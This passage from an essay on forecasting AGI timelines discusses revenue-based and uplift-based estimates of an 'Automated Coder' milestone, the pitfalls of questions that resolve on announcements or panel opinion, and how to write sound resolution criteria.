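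The flat version could pass in 2030 too, because $5 billion a year for 20 years is $100 billion. Almost any profitable system can generate $100 billion given enough time, so the phrase needs a time limit. With a ten-year limit, the flat version would make only $50 billion and fail, while both growing versions would pass. The judge would also have to decide whether profits from improved versions of the system count, since few customers in 2045 will want software from 2030.

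Anyone forecasting the date under this wording would have to predict the judge's answers to all these questions, as well as the system's abilities and the company's profits.

### Forecasting ability from revenue

A forecaster can also use revenue as evidence of when AI will reach a certain ability, without making money part of the definition. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead added this method to the AI Futures Project's model in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026). They used it to forecast a milestone they call Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

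The method uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one number for each model. Lifland and colleagues found that the leading developer's revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index. They guessed how much revenue the leading developer would have when it achieved Automated Coder, converted that revenue to an index level, and used their model to estimate when AI would reach that level.

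Because the index was rising by about 15 points a year, the past relationship implied that revenue would grow tenfold each year. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* uses a lower central estimate of five to seven times a year, because its authors expected growth to slow. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, report that it is extremely rare for a technology company with more than $1 billion in revenue even to double it in a year. But OpenAI tripled its run rate in the year to August 2026, from $13 billion to over $40 billion, and Anthropic's rose from $1 billion to $9 billion in 2025 and then more than tripled in a single quarter.

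The method is sensitive to these guesses. Suppose, for illustration, that the leading developer has $60 billion in annual revenue and would achieve Automated Coder at $600 billion. That would take about 14 months if revenue grew sevenfold each year, 17 months if it grew fivefold, and 25 months if it only tripled, as OpenAI's did. If Automated Coder corresponds to $3 trillion instead, it would take 29 months at fivefold growth and 43 months at threefold growth.

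Nobody has a good way to work out what revenue figure would correspond to Automated Coder. A commenter on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), an earlier forecast from the same project, proposes watching for AI coding revenue to overtake the combined income of all software engineers. But that revenue would depend on price. If competing developers sold the same work for a tenth of an engineer's salary, coding AI could replace most engineers long before its revenue matched their old income.

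Lifland and colleagues acknowledge several other weaknesses. Besides what its models can do, a developer's revenue depends on its margins and on how much computing it uses to serve customers. Even if margins and computing stayed the same, the past relationship between the index and revenue might not continue. The computing problem could be worst near the milestone, because a company with an almost fully automated programmer might move its computers from customers to research. Its revenue would then stall just as its AI was improving fastest.

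They prefer to forecast from uplift, which is how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. In the simple version, one of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, estimates that AI makes these programmers twice as fast and that Automated Coder would make them 20 times as fast. He assumes that the extra speed, which is uplift minus one, doubles every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, so counting from August 2026 gives May 2028. Requiring a speed-up of 32 times instead would make the date less than four months later, so this forecast depends much less on the exact definition of the milestone. But it also depends on people's estimates of how much faster they work, which can easily be too high.

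AI can also seem ahead of schedule to a forecaster who relies on revenue and far behind to one who relies on uplift. In an exchange published on Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, one side notes that uplift had reached only 17% of what AI 2027, the group's scenario from 2025, had predicted for that point. The other replies that AI company revenue had since overtaken the scenario's prediction.

Lifland and colleagues were encouraged that forecasts based on revenue, uplift and the length of tasks AI can complete gave similar dates for Automated Coder. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same three people chose the key numbers for all three methods. They say they tried not to look at the results while choosing, but admit they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. Their summary of the November update does not list revenue among its methods.

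### Forecasting an announcement

On both Metaculus questions, forecasters predict when somebody will have "devised, tested, and publicly announced" the system. This wording makes the questions easier to settle, but it means a forecast of 2032 is for when the public will hear about the system, which could be well after a company builds it. The Forecasting Research Institute requires AGI to be commercially available, so a system that a company used only in its own laboratories would not count. An AI company could reach Automated Coder, however, without selling the system to anyone.

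Questions that depend on a company's own claim are harder to interpret. Suppose a forecaster is asked whether OpenAI will announce by 2030 that it has achieved AGI. She thinks there is a 30% chance that it will have built AGI by then, a 50% chance that it would announce AGI if it had built it, and a 20% chance that it would announce AGI if it hadn't. Her forecast for an announcement should be 29%, made up of 15% for a true announcement and 14% for a false one. If OpenAI then made the announcement, she should think there was only about a 52% chance that it had built AGI.

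Suppose a change in OpenAI's contracts gives it less reason to be careful about such claims. The forecaster raises the chance of an announcement to 70% if the company has AGI and 30% if it doesn't. Her forecast for the announcement rises from 29% to 42%, though her view of the technology hasn't changed. The end of the AGI clause in April 2026 may have had a similar effect, since an announcement no longer threatened Microsoft's rights.

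It can even be unclear whether an announcement has happened. If a forecasting question required OpenAI to "announce AGI", somebody would have to decide whether Brockman's press-briefing remarks about the AGI era count.

The Forecasting Research Institute relies on a panel instead of companies, and its question resolves when more than half of the panelists agree that AGI exists. The panelists have less to gain from the answer than OpenAI does, but the forecast is still about people's opinions. If most panelists took three years to accept that a system qualified, the date would be three years late.

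Forecasts of opinions are also easy to misreport. According to a discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, panelists predicted what share of the panel would say that AI most resembled the "rapid" scenario, and the institute presented their average answer of 23% as the chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. A predicted share and a probability can be very different. If everybody were certain that exactly 23% of the panel would choose "rapid", the chance of a majority choosing it would be zero. The institute corrected the wording after critics pointed out the problem.

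Letting one person decide whether a system is AGI is simpler but no more reliable. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* is a small betting market on whether the system that settles the Metaculus question will deserve to be called AGI. It has shown a 76% chance that the criteria are too weak, but its creator decides the outcome by whether he feels comfortable calling the system AGI, so bettors are partly forecasting his feelings.

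### Writing better resolution criteria

Resolution criteria are the written conditions that decide whether a forecast event has happened. A work-based question could read as follows:

*Will a developer finish, before 1 January 2031, an AI system that outperforms the median professional on at least 80% of test tasks in each of 50 non-physical occupations, at no more than twice the cost of the professional's time?*

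It would need several rules to go with it:

- Independent testers choose the occupations at random from an official list after the developer has finished the system.
- Experienced people in each occupation compare the work without knowing who or what produced it. The professionals can use any software available in 2025.
- The cost includes failed attempts and the time people spend checking the work.
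- Testers have until the end of 2032, but what counts is the date on which the developer finished the system.
- If nobody tests a leading system by then, the question is void.
- Statements by AI companies don't count as evidence.

Choosing the occupations late keeps a developer from training a system for those jobs alone. The cost rule deals with cheap systems that succeed once in ten attempts. Dating AGI from the system's completion records when the ability existed rather than when it was tested. Cancelling the question if nobody runs the test prevents a "no" that reflects only a lack of money for testing. The rules would still miss a system that a company kept secret. The test would also be expensive, so the question's writer should find someone to fund it before asking for forecasts.

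A question about profit yields a forecast about a business, however carefully it is written. It should name the company, require audited accounts, and state whether earlier losses count and whether the amount is adjusted for inflation. If the question is about the "ability to generate" profit, it also needs a time limit, a named judge and a rule about later versions of the system.

A forecast should use the same definition of AGI throughout. The Forecasting Research Institute's post defines AGI by comparison with a professional at the 90th percentile, but a footnote describes it as AI that outperforms "the top human performance". The best surgeon or programmer in the world is far better than one at the 90th percentile, so a reader who relies on the footnote will think the experts were forecasting something harder than they were.

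Forecasters also need to know whether to allow for a deliberate slowdown. Lifland and colleagues admit they had been unclear about this, and that some of them had assumed one thing while their published notes implied another. Their August dates assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. Asking for one forecast with that assumption and one without would show how much of an expected delay comes from politics.

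A long-range forecast is more useful if it includes earlier milestones, because people can then see that it is going wrong before its final date. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic some credit for predicting "powerful AI" at all, but says it would have been better if the company had defined the term more precisely and predicted what would come first. The post tries to make the prediction falsifiable by describing what progress up to 2027 would have to look like for it to come true.

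Question writers can easily find gaps in their wording by asking several people to resolve the question for invented cases before it opens. The cases could include a brilliant system that a university gives away but the law bars from most workplaces, a collection of a thousand narrow programs behind one chat window, and a system that passes every test but whose owner never releases it. If these people reach different answers, forecasters will probably interpret the question differently too.
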